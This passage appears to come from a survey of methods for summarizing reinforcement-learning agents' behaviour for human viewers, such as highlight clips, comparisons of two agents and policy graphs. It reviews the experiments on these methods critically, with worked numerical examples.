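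- *Transition value* picks out local minima and maxima. A state is a local minimum if none of the states that have followed it is worth less, and a local maximum if none is worth more.
- *Sequences* are the likeliest routes from a local minimum to a valuable local maximum, so they show the agent getting out of trouble.

Local minima can catch bad situations whose importance is low because every action there is about equally good.

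The counts come from training as well as from later test runs, so a state can rank as uncertain because the agent tried many actions there while learning, even though the clips come only from the test runs. Counting visits also requires states that recur. In the game used for the experiment, a state has four features with six possible values each, so there are at most 1,296 states. An agent that sees camera images almost never meets exactly the same state twice, and Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that such agents would need a learned model of familiarity instead.

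The algorithm also handles variety differently from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. When a new clip arrives and the summary already holds k clips, the algorithm tries dropping each of the k + 1 clips and keeps the set with the highest product of its largest and smallest distances between clips. For example, if a summary has room for three clips and the four candidates are at positions 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on a single scale, dropping 0.1 leaves a largest distance of 1 and a smallest of 0.5, for a product of 0.5. Dropping any other candidate gives 0.36 or less, so the algorithm drops 0.1. This rule can replace any clip in the summary, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can replace only the one nearest the new clip. But the distance in the experiment was the difference in game score between two moments, so the same jump early and late in a game counted as variety.

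For the experiment, Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps from log to log across a river to reach a lily pad. The first agent had well-tuned vision and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from far away and reached level 2.0 on average. Its long sight made it so cautious on the road that 3,027 of its 4,326 lost lives came from running out of moves. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the others. It never jumped onto a log and never left level 1.

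The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. They called the agents only "players", hoping that participants would think they were human. Each participant saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with clips of all three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. The participants rated how far each player could get and how much help it needed, and marked the regions where it spent its time. The table gives the distance between their answers and the agents' real performance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible mismatch. The first two columns of figures concern the comparison between the three agents.

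| Clips shown | Level reached | Help needed | Where the over-cautious agent spends its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Certain states | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Uncertain states | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
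| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people and that a mixture works better. The results for frequency support this well. Frequent states alone gave participants a perfect idea of the levels but the worst idea of which agents needed help. Infrequent states did roughly the reverse, and the two together did well on both. The results for certainty support the conclusion less well, because clips of states where the agent was certain compared the agents about as well as any mixture did. More variety did not always help. The summary with one clip of each kind did badly on both comparisons, and participants were least confident with it. A single sequence of up to 80 steps did much better on both.

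The experiment also asked participants where each player needed practice, and their answers about the agent that avoided the river look poor with every kind of summary. This may be partly because of how the answers were scored. Sequeira and Gervasio based the correct answer on the number of deaths in each region and left out lives lost by running out of moves. An agent that never enters the river never dies there, so a participant who noticed that it couldn't cross and answered "the river" would have been marked wrong.

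None of the eleven summaries used the difference between action values, so the experiment compares the new elements with each other but not with importance.

### Scoring a whole run

Amir and Amir suggested that importance could belong to a whole trajectory instead of a state. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, work this out. They multiply the highest-minus-lowest difference at each step by a second factor and average the result over the run τ:

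I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ [maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)] × |V(s) / V(s_final)|

The second factor is supposed to measure how close the agent is to its goal. Suppose a spacecraft hovers without landing, with a difference of 10 and a factor of 0.3 at every step. In another run it lands, with a difference of 8 and a factor that averages 0.6. The hovering run ranks first on the difference alone, but multiplying by the factor gives it an average of 3 and the landing run 4.8, so the landing run ranks first.

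Something like this happened in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Clifford F and colleagues collected runs from the whole of an agent's training and ranked them. When they ranked by difference alone, the top five runs all lasted 1,000 steps, the time limit, and had an average reward of 117. When the ranking also used the second factor, the top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the improvement was small, from 70.0 steps to 68.8.

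They then explain the best run by showing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. At each step in turn, the software makes the agent take a different action from the one it took, then lets it carry on. In Acrobot, every alternative to the run chosen with the second factor took longer, while some alternatives to the run chosen by difference alone were shorter. Viewers of an ordinary clip have to guess whether the agent's route was a good one, and these comparisons give them some evidence.

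The score is less convincing as a way of choosing what to show. It does well in these tests if it finds runs with a high reward, but anyone with the recordings could find those by sorting them by reward. A summary made of an agent's best runs would also hide its failures.

The second factor can even be larger for worse states, which is the reverse of what it should be. In Acrobot the agent loses a point at each step, so a state about 60 steps from the goal has a value of roughly −60 and one next to the goal roughly −1. The ratio is then about 60 far from the goal and 1 close to it. Clifford F and colleagues also say that the method is less useful once an agent is fully trained, because its runs are then nearly all alike. They have not tested the explanations on people.

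### Showing where two agents differ

Someone choosing between two agents can compare a summary of each, but the summaries may look the same. Two good driving agents will both rank an emergency stop among their most important moments, and both will brake. They may drive quite differently the rest of the time, but the summaries wouldn't show it. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer still doesn't know what each agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

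To compare two agents, Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, choose states in which the agents take different actions. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, has one agent, the Leader, play the game, and at every step checks which action the other, the Disagreer, would take. When the actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for a few steps while the algorithm records the states it reaches. The algorithm then returns the game to the point of disagreement and the Leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader's actions determine which situations come up.

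This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many are trivial. Two cars that overtake on different sides may end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir rank each disagreement by how far apart in value the two routes end. Since action values differ in scale from agent to agent, they first rescale each agent's values to lie between 0 and 1:

Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled action value there. The score of a disagreement is the difference between the two final states after adding up both agents' values for each:

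I = |V(Leader's final state) − V(Disagreer's final state)|

If the two agents value the Leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.7, and the Disagreer's at 0.4 and 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 0.7. The score is the difference between them, 0.9. For the two overtaking cars, the totals would be almost equal, so the score would be close to 0.

The score is high when the agents agree about which outcome is better. If one agent values the final states at 0.9 and 0.3, and the other at 0.3 and 0.9, each state's total is 1.2 and the score is 0. The summary can therefore leave out a conflict in preferences, such as one car prioritising speed and the other distance, even though this may be exactly what a buyer wants to know.

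Two experiments compared DISAGREEMENTS with a version of HIGHLIGHTS that scored a state's importance by the difference between its best and second-best action values. In the first, 74 people recruited online saw pairs of Frogger agents and picked the better player, earning a bonus for each correct answer. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points, the agent with limited vision 55,000, and the agent with half the training 50,000. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, and the other watched DISAGREEMENTS videos that showed both agents on the same screen. Each summary had five clips of ten states.

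The DISAGREEMENTS group did better on all three pairs. The difference was clearest for the two pairs that included the expert, and smaller but still statistically significant for the third (p = 0.018). People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS videos often thought the expert was indecisive. Amitai and Amir attribute this to a clip in which the frog hops back and forth between logs, so one clip in five may have been enough to distort the comparison.

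Seeing both agents in the same situation at the same time probably makes them easier to compare, however the situation is chosen. The experiment had no group that saw the agents together in randomly chosen states, so it cannot separate the effect of choosing particular states from the effect of showing the agents together.

The second experiment tested whether people could tell how agents differed in their driving on a simulated motorway. One agent had learned to go fast with a clear lane ahead, another to keep its distance from other cars, and a third to go fast in the right-hand lane. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary and said which of two agents showed more of a given trait. They did clearly better with DISAGREEMENTS on one of the two pairs (p = 0.014), but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. On one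 question about the other pair, they did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, but not significantly. Participants had no clear preference between the methods.

There is therefore good evidence that DISAGREEMENTS helps people pick the stronger player, but little that it helps them understand how two agents' priorities differ. This may be partly because the score cancels out opposing preferences.

### Has the update helped?

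The two agents can also be the same agent before and after an update. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked whether people can tell if their own feedback has improved an agent. Their agent moved around a grid, where it gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green ball. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every move.

In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play on one board and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The software then picked, from a bank of policies trained in advance, the one that agreed most with all the corrections so far. The participant could accept the new policy or keep the old one. Solomon and colleagues recruited 308 people, analysed the results of 280, and divided them into four groups:

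- 62 people saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just given feedback on.
- 76 saw them on a randomly chosen board.
- 73 saw them on a board where their scores differed most, which Solomon and colleagues call a salient contrast.
- 69 saw no demonstration. They learned that the agent had changed, and the update took effect without asking them.

In this last group, 74 per cent of the updates improved the agent's score on the feedback board, but only 65 per cent improved its average score over 18 varied boards. At least 9 per cent of the updates therefore helped on the board people were looking at without helping overall.

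People who saw the salient contrast chose the policy with the better average over the 18 boards more often than any other group. The gap was widest for harmful updates, which they judged correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent, worse than chance, for people who saw the feedback board again. The feedback board group saw a true demonstration, but on the one board where the software had fitted the new policy to their corrections. They did better than the salient contrast group when asked whether a helpful update had improved play on that board, with 89.8 per cent correct against 77.7 per cent.

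At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for money. The salient-contrast group was the only one in which people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than people who chose to play themselves. This is some evidence of appropriate trust, though the group was clearly more willing overall to choose the agent only in comparison with the random-board group. Satisfaction did not reflect these differences. The three groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied, and the people who saw the feedback board again were the most likely to feel they could see how their feedback had changed the agent.

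Showing the board with the largest difference can still mislead. Suppose the old policy wins by 1 point on 17 of the 18 boards and loses by 5 on the last. The old policy is better by 0.67 points on average, but the demonstration would use the last board and show the new policy winning easily.

Finding that board also requires scoring both policies by what the user wants. This was easy in the experiment because Solomon and colleagues set the points themselves and told the participants what they were. But people often train agents from feedback because nobody can write down such a list of points, and the software would then need another way to find revealing situations. It could look for states where the old and new policies disagree, as Amitai and Amir do, but it would have to rank those states by the agents' own value estimates, which the feedback may have made worse.

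## Representative states: summaries from which the policy can be inferred

The methods described so far mostly choose a state for its own properties, such as a large difference between action values or a disagreement between two agents. A rival aim is to choose *representative* states, which need not be dramatic but should let a viewer work out what the agent does everywhere else.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the aim as

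max ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*), with |T| = k

Here T is a summary of k state-action pairs, and M is a model of the observer, a procedure that guesses the whole policy from those pairs. The guess is π̂(T, M), the agent's real policy is π\*, and ρ measures how similar the two are. For example, ρ could be the share of unseen states in which the guessed policy chooses the same action as the agent.

HIGHLIGHTS picks the same clips regardless of who will watch them. A summary designed for reconstructing the policy depends on M, a model of how people generalise from examples, so the designer has to choose that model.

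### Two observers on a small grid

Researchers have mainly tried two models of the observer. An observer who uses *imitation learning* expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar state in the summary. An observer who uses *inverse reinforcement learning* works out the agent's goal and predicts the action that would best achieve it.

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time on the grid below. Both observers know the layout. The second also knows that the agent takes a shortest route to one of the two coloured tiles, but not which one. The summary consists of the two moves marked with arrows.

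| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | → | | blue | ← | red |
| Middle row | | | | | |
| Bottom row | | | ? | | |

To predict what the agent will do in the square with the question mark, the imitator copies the nearest example. The move on the right is 2.2 squares away in a straight line and the move on the left is 2.8, so the imitator copies the move on the right and predicts a step to the left. The other observer notices that the move on the left is consistent with heading for either tile, but that the move on the right takes the agent away from red. This observer concludes that the agent must be going to the blue tile and predicts a step up.

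If the agent is going to the blue tile, the second observer is right about all 12 squares that the summary leaves out, and the imitator is right about ten (where two first moves are equally good, either counts). Adding a third example, a move up from the square with the question mark, would correct the imitator's mistakes. The second observer would learn nothing new from it, and needs only the move on the right. The shortest sufficient summary is therefore one move for the second observer and three for the imitator.

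Inverse reinforcement learning does better here because the agent is competent. If a flaw in its training made the agent step left from the square with the question mark, the imitator would predict that move correctly, while the observer using inverse reinforcement learning would not. A summary designed for an observer who assumes the agent has no faults can therefore mislead someone looking for them.

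### Robots that communicate their objectives

Researchers had already chosen demonstrations to teach an objective to a machine. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, applied the idea to people. Their simulated car gets a reward that is a weighted sum of features:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The features φ include closeness to another car, acceleration, turning and distance from the goal. The weights θ determine whether the car drives cautiously or aggressively. A viewer starts with many possible sets of weights in mind, and each example makes some of them less plausible. The software adds whichever example most increases the probability of the true weights, up to a maximum of ten.

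A perfect observer could reject any set of weights that would have produced a slightly different path, but people cannot see such small differences. Suppose a viewer thinks a car is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive. On an empty road the two kinds of car would take paths that differ by 0.1 on some scale, and in a tight merge the paths would differ by 2. Huang and colleagues modelled imperfect viewers in two ways:

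- The viewer rejects a hypothesis only if the path it predicts differs from the observed path by more than a tolerance τ. With τ = 1, the merge settles the question and the empty road leaves it open.
- The viewer multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by e^(−λd), where d is the difference between the paths. With λ = 1, the probability of the correct hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.88 after the merge, but only to 0.525 after the empty road.

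They also tried three measures of difference: the reward lost, the physical distance between the paths, and whether the car followed the same strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car or behind it.

The software could choose from 21,216 traffic situations. It chose only one for a perfect observer, because that one ruled out every other set of weights, and more for imperfect observers. After watching the examples, 161 people predicted which of four paths the car would take in six new situations. The examples chosen with a tolerance and physical distance worked best. They worked significantly better than the single example for a perfect observer (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than eight situations picked at random, which another 28 people saw (p = 0.23).

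The reason seems to be that the examples left out some of the car's strategies. People who saw the car merge ahead of another car but never behind one tended to assume that it always merged ahead, and they predicted its merging worse than people who had seen no merging at all. When Huang and colleagues made sure that the summary included every strategy, it did beat the random situations (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

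They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone does not capture how people generalise. Someone who had worked out how the car trades safety against speed would expect it to merge behind when the gap ahead was too small. Expecting the car to repeat what it did last time is closer to imitation.

### When the summary suits the wrong observer

Lage and colleagues tested how much it matters to have the right observer in mind. They built a summary for each kind of observer, gave both summaries to both simulated observers, and measured how well each one reconstructed the policy. They did this in three domains:

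- a 9 × 9 grid with tiles of five colours, each worth a different reward between −100 and 100
- a small Pac-Man board with one food pellet and one ghost
- a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent sees six measurements from a patient and decides which of two drugs to give, if any

Their imitator links every pair of states, more strongly the more similar they are, and spreads the known actions along these links to predict the others. The algorithm builds the summary by repeatedly adding the state that leaves the fewest wrong predictions.

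For the other observer, they used the SCOT algorithm. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) illustrate it in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that delivers a package in ten moves, two of them to get around some mud. If the robot loses 1 point per move, it must gain at least 10 for the delivery and lose at least 2 for entering the mud. Every demonstration limits the possible rewards in this way. SCOT looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that gives all the limits implied by the entire policy.

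The table gives the share of unseen states in which each observer predicted the right action. The summaries are those that Lage and colleagues later showed to people.

| Domain | Summary designed for | Imitator's accuracy | Accuracy with inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV simulator | Imitation | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| HIV simulator | Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Coloured grid | Imitation | 0.63 | 0.20 |
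| Coloured grid | Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.24 | 0.91 |

On the grid, both observers scored close to the 0.20 they would get by guessing when given the wrong summary. Lage and colleagues chose these four summaries partly because they showed the pattern clearly, so the losses may be larger than usual. But the averages over 75 runs mostly showed the same pattern. In Pac-Man, the observer using inverse reinforcement learning did about as well with either summary.

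Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) report similar simulations in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*. No summary of the grid, even one with 48 states, worked well for both observers. In Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, some summaries worked better than others. In the HIV simulator, for instance, clips of two or three steps helped the imitator more than clips of four.

Another result from the HIV simulator shows that the choice of ρ matters too, because an observer can score poorly on accuracy but well on value. Given a summary of four-step clips designed for inverse reinforcement learning, the imitator predicted many actions wrongly, but its policy had nearly as high a value as the real one. Presumably most of its errors were in states where the choice of drug made little difference.

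### Which kind of observer people are

Lage and colleagues then showed their summaries to 147 people recruited online. They left out Pac-Man because people might already have ideas about how to play it. Each person saw one summary from one domain, predicted the agent's action in nine new states, and explained how they had decided. For the HIV simulator, the researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements.

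In the HIV task, 78 per cent of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test. Only one participant described working out what the treatment was for. People who saw the summary designed for imitation got 45 per cent of the actions right, compared with 33 per cent for the other summary (p < 0.001) and 25 per cent for guessing.

On the grid, 20 people (27 per cent) described inferring a goal and got 66 per cent right, while 11 (15 per cent) described imitation and got 27 per cent right. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. Overall accuracy was about the same with either summary (38 and 37 per cent), and even the people who described inferring a goal did no better with the summary designed for them.

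So the human evidence supports matching the summary to the observer in one of the two domains. It more strongly supports the claim that people reason differently in different settings, probably because inferring a goal requires some idea of what the goals could be. In their talk slides for *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues write Pac-Man's reward as a combination of pellets and ghosts, but use question marks for the HIV treatment reward. A doctor who knew what the six measurements meant might not have resorted to matching bar charts.

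People also did much worse than the simulated observers, which got 67 to 100 per cent of the same test states right when given the summary designed for them. Some participants thought the agent on the grid was trying to reach the centre of the screen, despite instructions that it responded only to the colours of the tiles. Even when a person does imitate, as an algorithm assumes, the algorithm's measure of which states are similar may not match the person's.

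Lee and colleagues found another difference between ideal observers and people. In their first study, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations in each of three simple grid games and then had to find the best route in new situations. They answered correctly 61 per cent of the time after seeing the demonstrations with the most information about the reward, compared with 65 per cent for medium information and 67 per cent for low. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't support choosing the demonstrations that would teach an ideal observer most. Participants also tended to rate the most informative demonstrations as the least informative.

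A second study gave 108 people five demonstrations per game, which in principle contained all the information they needed, but no group got more than half of the hardest questions right. In this study, 68 per cent of participants' comments suggested inverse reinforcement learning, compared with 32 per cent in the first. Seeing more examples may encourage people to look for a goal. The tutorial probably also encouraged this by telling them which kinds of event earned or lost points.

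### Choosing when to take over

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) applies reconstruction to the decision of when a person should take over from an agent driving a car. The person, the "terminator" of the title, can take over for a fixed number of steps, but doing so carries a penalty. Before the drive, the person watches a summary meant to help them recognise situations in which the agent needs help.

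Menkes and colleagues propose three scores for a candidate summary, all of which use recordings that they hold back for testing:

1. Train several neural networks to estimate action values from the summary alone, and several more from all the training recordings. Divide the variance among the estimates of the first group by the variance among those of the second. A lower ratio is better.
2. Take the average estimate of each group and square the difference between them. Lower is again better.
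3. Train a classifier on the summary to predict the agent's action from the state, and average the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the agent's real actions. Higher is better.

The first score is higher when the networks agree, even if they are wrong. For example, networks trained only on clips of clear road might all predict that a tailgater is harmless. The third score models the viewer as an imitator and penalises confident mistakes. A summary that leads the classifier to assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to the real actions in three states scores −0.84. A summary that leads to 0.6 in all three states scores higher, at −0.51, although its average probability is lower.

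There are too many possible summaries to score them all, so Menkes and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It starts by scoring random sets of episodes. In each round it keeps some of the best sets, makes new ones by mixing episodes from two good sets, and adds a few random ones.

The experiment used a simulated car with a deliberate fault on a four-lane motorway. In three lanes the car followed a well-trained policy, but in the leftmost lane it used a crude policy built around a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. Each of 160 people watched a summary of five episodes with either a high or a low value of the third score. They then saw ten pairs of driving scenes, each paused at some point, and chose the scene in each pair where they would rather take over. Five of the pairs had a correct answer, because one scene stopped just as the car was about to drive badly.

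People who had seen the high-scoring summary chose correctly more often (p = 0.02), so the score does measure something that matters to viewers. But the experiment compared this summary only with a low-scoring one. No group saw a HIGHLIGHTS summary, randomly chosen episodes or nothing, so some of the difference could come from the low-scoring summary making people's choices worse. This is a real possibility because in Huang and colleagues' merging result, a one-sided set of examples was worse than none. A summary in which the car always stayed out of the leftmost lane could have had the same effect.

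The task was also easier than supervising a car. Participants knew that they had to take over in one of the two scenes, so they never had to decide whether to intervene. They also faced no penalty for an unnecessary takeover. Menkes and colleagues have not tested the other two scores on people.

In an earlier pilot, participants watched a summary and then tried to pick out the same agent from among others that drove quite differently. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to pick an agent that crashed, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. Neither model of the observer predicts this. An imitator would use the collision to predict what happens in similar states, and would still take the rest of the summary into account. One crash can dominate a viewer's impression of the agent, even if the algorithm chose the episode for a different reason.

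### Common states or critical ones

Menkes and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that reconstructing the policy is the right aim for takeovers. In their example, a car on an open road changes lanes for no reason, often enough that a summary has to show it if viewers are to predict the car's actions accurately. But the lane changes don't affect the safety or length of the journey, so the driver has no reason to intervene.

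The score they tested has this weakness because it averages over states from the agent's ordinary driving. It could still reveal the fault in their experiment, since that fault covered a whole lane and followed a simple rule, but a rarer fault could easily go undetected.

Suppose a fault affects 1 per cent of states. With a summary that shows the fault, the classifier gives the agent's real action a probability of 0.8 in every state. With a summary that shows more ordinary driving instead, the probability rises to 0.85 in the other 99 per cent of states but is only 0.01 where the fault occurs. The summaries score −0.223 and −0.207 respectively, so the algorithm would choose the second, which omits the fault.

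A summary of critical states has the opposite problem, because it doesn't show a viewer how the car normally drives. When Huang and colleagues proposed such summaries in 2018, they argued that for most tasks a few critical states capture the essence of the policy, which may be true of what the agent must get right. But anyone who has to anticipate the car also needs to know its normal driving, like the passenger in the 2017 paper who is frightened when it suddenly brakes to merge behind another vehicle.

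Amir and colleagues suggest telling viewers how likely each state is to occur, which would show how often emergencies happen but not the behaviour that the summary leaves out. Lage and colleagues propose combining reconstruction with importance, which could be done by weighting each prediction by the state's importance. For example, the faulty states could have an importance of 20, like the cliff edge discussed earlier, and all the others 0.2, like the open road. The summary that shows the fault would still score −0.22, but the score of the one that hides it would drop to −2.40. If the weights came from the agent's own action values, though, the summary could still hide a fault that the agent had wrongly learned to treat as harmless.

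Weighting also can't show what the agent does in situations missing from the recordings. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, warn that even the most informative clips from training may reveal little about how an agent behaves when conditions change. They propose showing the agent in a wider range of situations than it encountered in training.

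## Grouping similar states into skills

People who watch a few clips still have to judge which unseen situations resemble the ones they saw, and Lage and colleagues' participants often judged wrongly. Another kind of summary groups similar states for the viewer. An algorithm sorts the recorded states into clusters, someone describes each cluster, for example as "jumps to a higher ledge", and the viewer sees how the agent moves from one cluster to another. This kind of summary shows the clusters themselves, whereas Huang and colleagues used clusters only to keep near-duplicates out of a summary.

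Eight named skills are much easier to understand than 10,000 states, but the names are only useful if the states in each cluster belong together. Whether they do depends on how similarity is defined.

### Five ways for two states to be alike

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box* that surfacing refills the air if the submarine has picked up a diver, but otherwise the player loses a life. Only a few pixels show whether the submarine has a diver on board.

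Suppose the submarine is in the same place and low on air in two states, but has a diver on board in only one. Suppose also that 20 of the screen's 10,000 pixels show the diver.

| Measure of similarity | How the two states compare |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.8 per cent identical |
| Hand-made features | Identical if the list contains only position and air, different if it also counts divers |
| Agent's hidden layer | Probably far apart if the network has learned the rule about divers |
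| Action chosen | Different for a good agent, which surfaces in one state and looks for a diver in the other |
| What the agent reaches next | Different: a full air supply in one case, a search in the other |

An agent can also take the same action in states that have little else in common. A good agent might move up in one state to get air and in another to dodge an enemy. And two squares on either side of a wall are next to each other on a map, but the agent may need a dozen steps to get from one to the other.

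The best measure depends on what the viewer wants to know. Grouping by action helps to predict the next move, and grouping by what comes next shows where the agent is heading. The hidden layer gives some idea of which situations the network treats as alike.

### Early maps of the hidden layer

Zahavy and colleagues studied Deep Q-Networks that played three Atari games. They recorded 120,000 states and, for each one, the list of 512 numbers that the network's last hidden layer produced. They then used t-SNE to turn these lists into a map on which each state is a point. t-SNE converts the distances between lists into probabilities that two states are neighbours, then moves the points until the same pairs are neighbours on the map, as far as possible.

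The map has no labels, so Zahavy and colleagues coloured its points according to features they had programmed by hand, such as the player's position and lives left, and clicked on points to see the corresponding game screens. If a cluster had a clear entrance and exit, they treated it as a skill and described what the agent did there. They concluded that the networks had learned to organise states into a hierarchy without being trained to do so.

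They also automated part of this work with a variant of k-means clustering that takes time into account. It assigns a state to the cluster whose centre is closest to the state and its neighbours in the trajectory taken together. Suppose two clusters have centres at 0 and 10, and three consecutive states are at 4, 6 and 4. On its own, the middle state would belong to the second cluster. But the squared distances of all three states add up to 68 for the first centre and 88 for the second, so the middle state goes to the first cluster. This prevents the agent from seeming to leave a skill for a single step.

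In this automatic version, any direct move from one cluster to another counts as a skill, whether or not a person would recognise it as one. The skill's length is the average number of steps the agent spends in the first cluster before it reaches the second.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, raise two further objections. First, a t-SNE map can look quite different with another random seed or half as many states. Second, the scenes in an Atari game are fixed, so states with similar meanings usually look similar, which makes it hard to tell whether the network grouped them by meaning or by appearance.

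### CAPS: a graph with labels

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, draw the policy as a graph. Each node is a cluster, which they call an abstract state, and each arrow shows an action and the probability that it leads to another cluster. The method needs fewer than 500 recorded steps and works as follows:

1. For each step, record the state, the action, the agent's estimate of the state's value and the policy entropy.
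2. Add artificial points spread evenly over the data's range, and train a decision tree to tell them from the real ones. Regions where real points dominate become clusters.
3. Cut the tree at the height that gives the best compromise between accuracy and size.
4. Label each cluster with statements written by the user, such as "on the left slope" or "moving right quickly".
5. Mark the clusters with the lowest average policy entropy as critical. In the experiments these were the bottom 10 per cent.

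The height in step 3 minimises the sum of three terms: the error in the clusters' values, the average entropy of the actions within a cluster, and a penalty α for each cluster. If the agent brakes in nine of a cluster's ten states and accelerates in the other, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Suppose α is 0.05. Four clusters with a value error of 0.5 and an average entropy of 0.9 would total 1.6, eight with 0.2 and 0.4 would total 1.0, and sixteen with 0.15 and 0.3 would total 1.25, so the method would choose eight. The printed formula for the value error leaves out the reward the agent collects on the way to the next cluster, so even a perfect graph would show an error where rewards differ between states.

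A statement becomes part of a label if it holds in a large enough share of the cluster's states. The user also specifies which statements exclude each other, and the software joins those with "or". With a low enough threshold, this always produces a label, but the label may be uninformative. In Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, one label describes the pole as standing up, the cart as moving left or right, and its position as on the left or in the middle. An earlier method accepted only statements that held in every state, and it produced no label for this cluster.

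The graph is easier to read for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. At the bottom, the car alternates between its three actions to gain speed. High on the left slope, it stops accelerating and relies on gravity, and CAPS marks this cluster as critical.

Averaging the entropy over a cluster can hide individual critical states. If nine states have an entropy of 1.5 bits and the tenth has an entropy of 0, the average is 1.35 bits, and the graph does not show that the tenth state differs. A rare emergency may also be missing altogether, since it may not occur within 500 steps.

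### Eighty per cent against ten

McCalmon and colleagues report that people interpreted the agent correctly 80 per cent of the time with CAPS, compared with 10 per cent for the next best method. They recruited workers online and showed each one a still picture from Mountain Car. Three groups had to find the matching cluster in a graph, made with CAPS, Zahavy and colleagues' method or a method by Topin and Veloso (2019). After learning the right answer, they predicted the car's next action. A fourth group saw no graph and only predicted the action.

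The figures of 80 and 10 per cent come from the 20 people in each group who took the longest to answer. The table's other result columns include everyone.

| Graph shown | People | Right cluster | Right action | Both right | Both right, 20 slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 5% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 10% |
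| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 80% |

With everyone included, the difference is still large, at 70 per cent against 16. McCalmon and colleagues remark that people who took longer generally did better, but on the measure used for the headline result, this holds mainly for CAPS. With Zahavy and colleagues' graph, the slowest people did worse than the group as a whole.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the CAPS graph had labels in words. Matching a picture of a car on a slope to a node labelled "on the left slope" is easy, so the result for choosing the right cluster is weak evidence that CAPS groups states better. The predictions of the next action are better evidence, since everyone knew the right node by then. People who saw CAPS were still right nearly twice as often, so its arrows were probably easier to read as well.

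The 3 per cent who answered correctly without a graph were one person out of 33. Random guessing among three actions would have been right about a third of the time, so the pictures must have made a wrong answer look obvious. The researchers chose Mountain Car because its solution is counterintuitive, and they picked the three pictures by hand. A graph would probably help less in a task where the agent does what people expect.

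Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) added answers to "what if" questions in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*. The software makes the agent take a different action in a critical cluster, then reports how long the agent takes to finish and how likely it is to fail. Students rated their confidence in their understanding before and after using the software.

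| Task | More confident | Less confident | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grid | 15 (29%) | 10 (20%) | 26 (51%) |
| Mountain Car | 21 (48%) | 8 (18%) | 15 (34%) |

The abstract gives 68.2 per cent as the share of people who became more confident, which matches neither row. Many people in the grid task started at the top of the scale, so their confidence ratings could not rise. The more useful result is that changes in confidence were roughly related to understanding. In the grid task, 80 per cent of those who became more confident correctly said how many steps the agent would need, compared with 40 per cent of those who became less confident. But everyone used the tool, so the study by Liu and colleagues can't show whether the "what if" answers added to the effect of the graph.

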